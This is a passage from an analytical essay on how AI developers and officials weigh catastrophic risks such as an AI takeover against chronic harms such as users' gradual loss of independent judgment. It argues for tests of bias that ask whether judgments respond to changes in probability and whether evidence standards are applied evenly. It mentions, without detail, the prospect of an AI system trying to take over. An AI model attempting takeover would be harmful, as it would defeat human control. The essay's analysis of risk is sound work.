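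None of these events came close to the harm that frameworks define as catastrophic. They matter for their signal value. If unskilled intruders can reach a company's research, a hostile government probably can too. Christiano fears that a rival could then use stolen methods to get ahead while the company slowed down for safety. The intrusions are good evidence of weak security, but much weaker evidence for a separate step in the argument, that an AI system would try to take over.

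A list of incidents also depends on what companies look for. Intrusions and cyberattacks leave records that security staff can recognise, whereas a gradual loss of independent judgment among users does not. A list with four cybersecurity incidents and no reports of accumulative harm would therefore not show that cyberattacks are the greater danger. Companies that set their priorities by counting incidents would underrate chronic harms, just as a planner underrates Hazard B by thinking it harmless after 30 years without a disaster.

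### How to tell a bias from a judgment

To learn why someone gives priority to catastrophe, one has to look at how they respond to evidence as well as what they spend on. Their judgment should change when the probability does. If good evidence lowered the chance of a takeover from 10% to 1%, its expected harm would fall by nine tenths. So would its score under the formula that counts N deaths as N^α, however large α is, because catastrophe aversion gives extra weight to the size of a loss and not to its probability. An official who found the case for spending just as strong at 1% as at 10% could not defend this by catastrophe aversion. The official might be following the maximin rule, but would then have to explain why no defensible range of probabilities was available.

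Christiano raised his estimate in response to new evidence, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. Both became more cautious, so these cases do not show whether either would relax after reassuring news. A company would provide better evidence if it said in advance which test results would make it less worried, and then moved staff to other problems when it got those results.

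One test for bias is whether people give equal priority to equally harmful catastrophes when one is less frightening. Suppose a sudden AI takeover and a slow collapse of institutions are equally likely, would kill the same number of people and would cost the same to prevent. Someone who cares about the size of the loss should give them equal priority. If only the takeover gets attention, dread explains this better than concern about the size of the loss. In practice the two differ in other ways, and an AI developer may reasonably spend less on a slow danger if there will be time to correct it. But the developer should be able to say who will notice the danger and what they will do about it.

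People should also ask for the same quality of evidence for every kind of harm. Nobody has demonstrated a 10% chance of takeover in a trial or shown that years of conversation with an assistant damage a person's judgment. A company applies a double standard if it acts on expert opinion about takeovers but demands a controlled study before it acts on accumulative harm. So does a critic who dismisses takeovers as speculation but accepts accumulative harm because social media seems similar.
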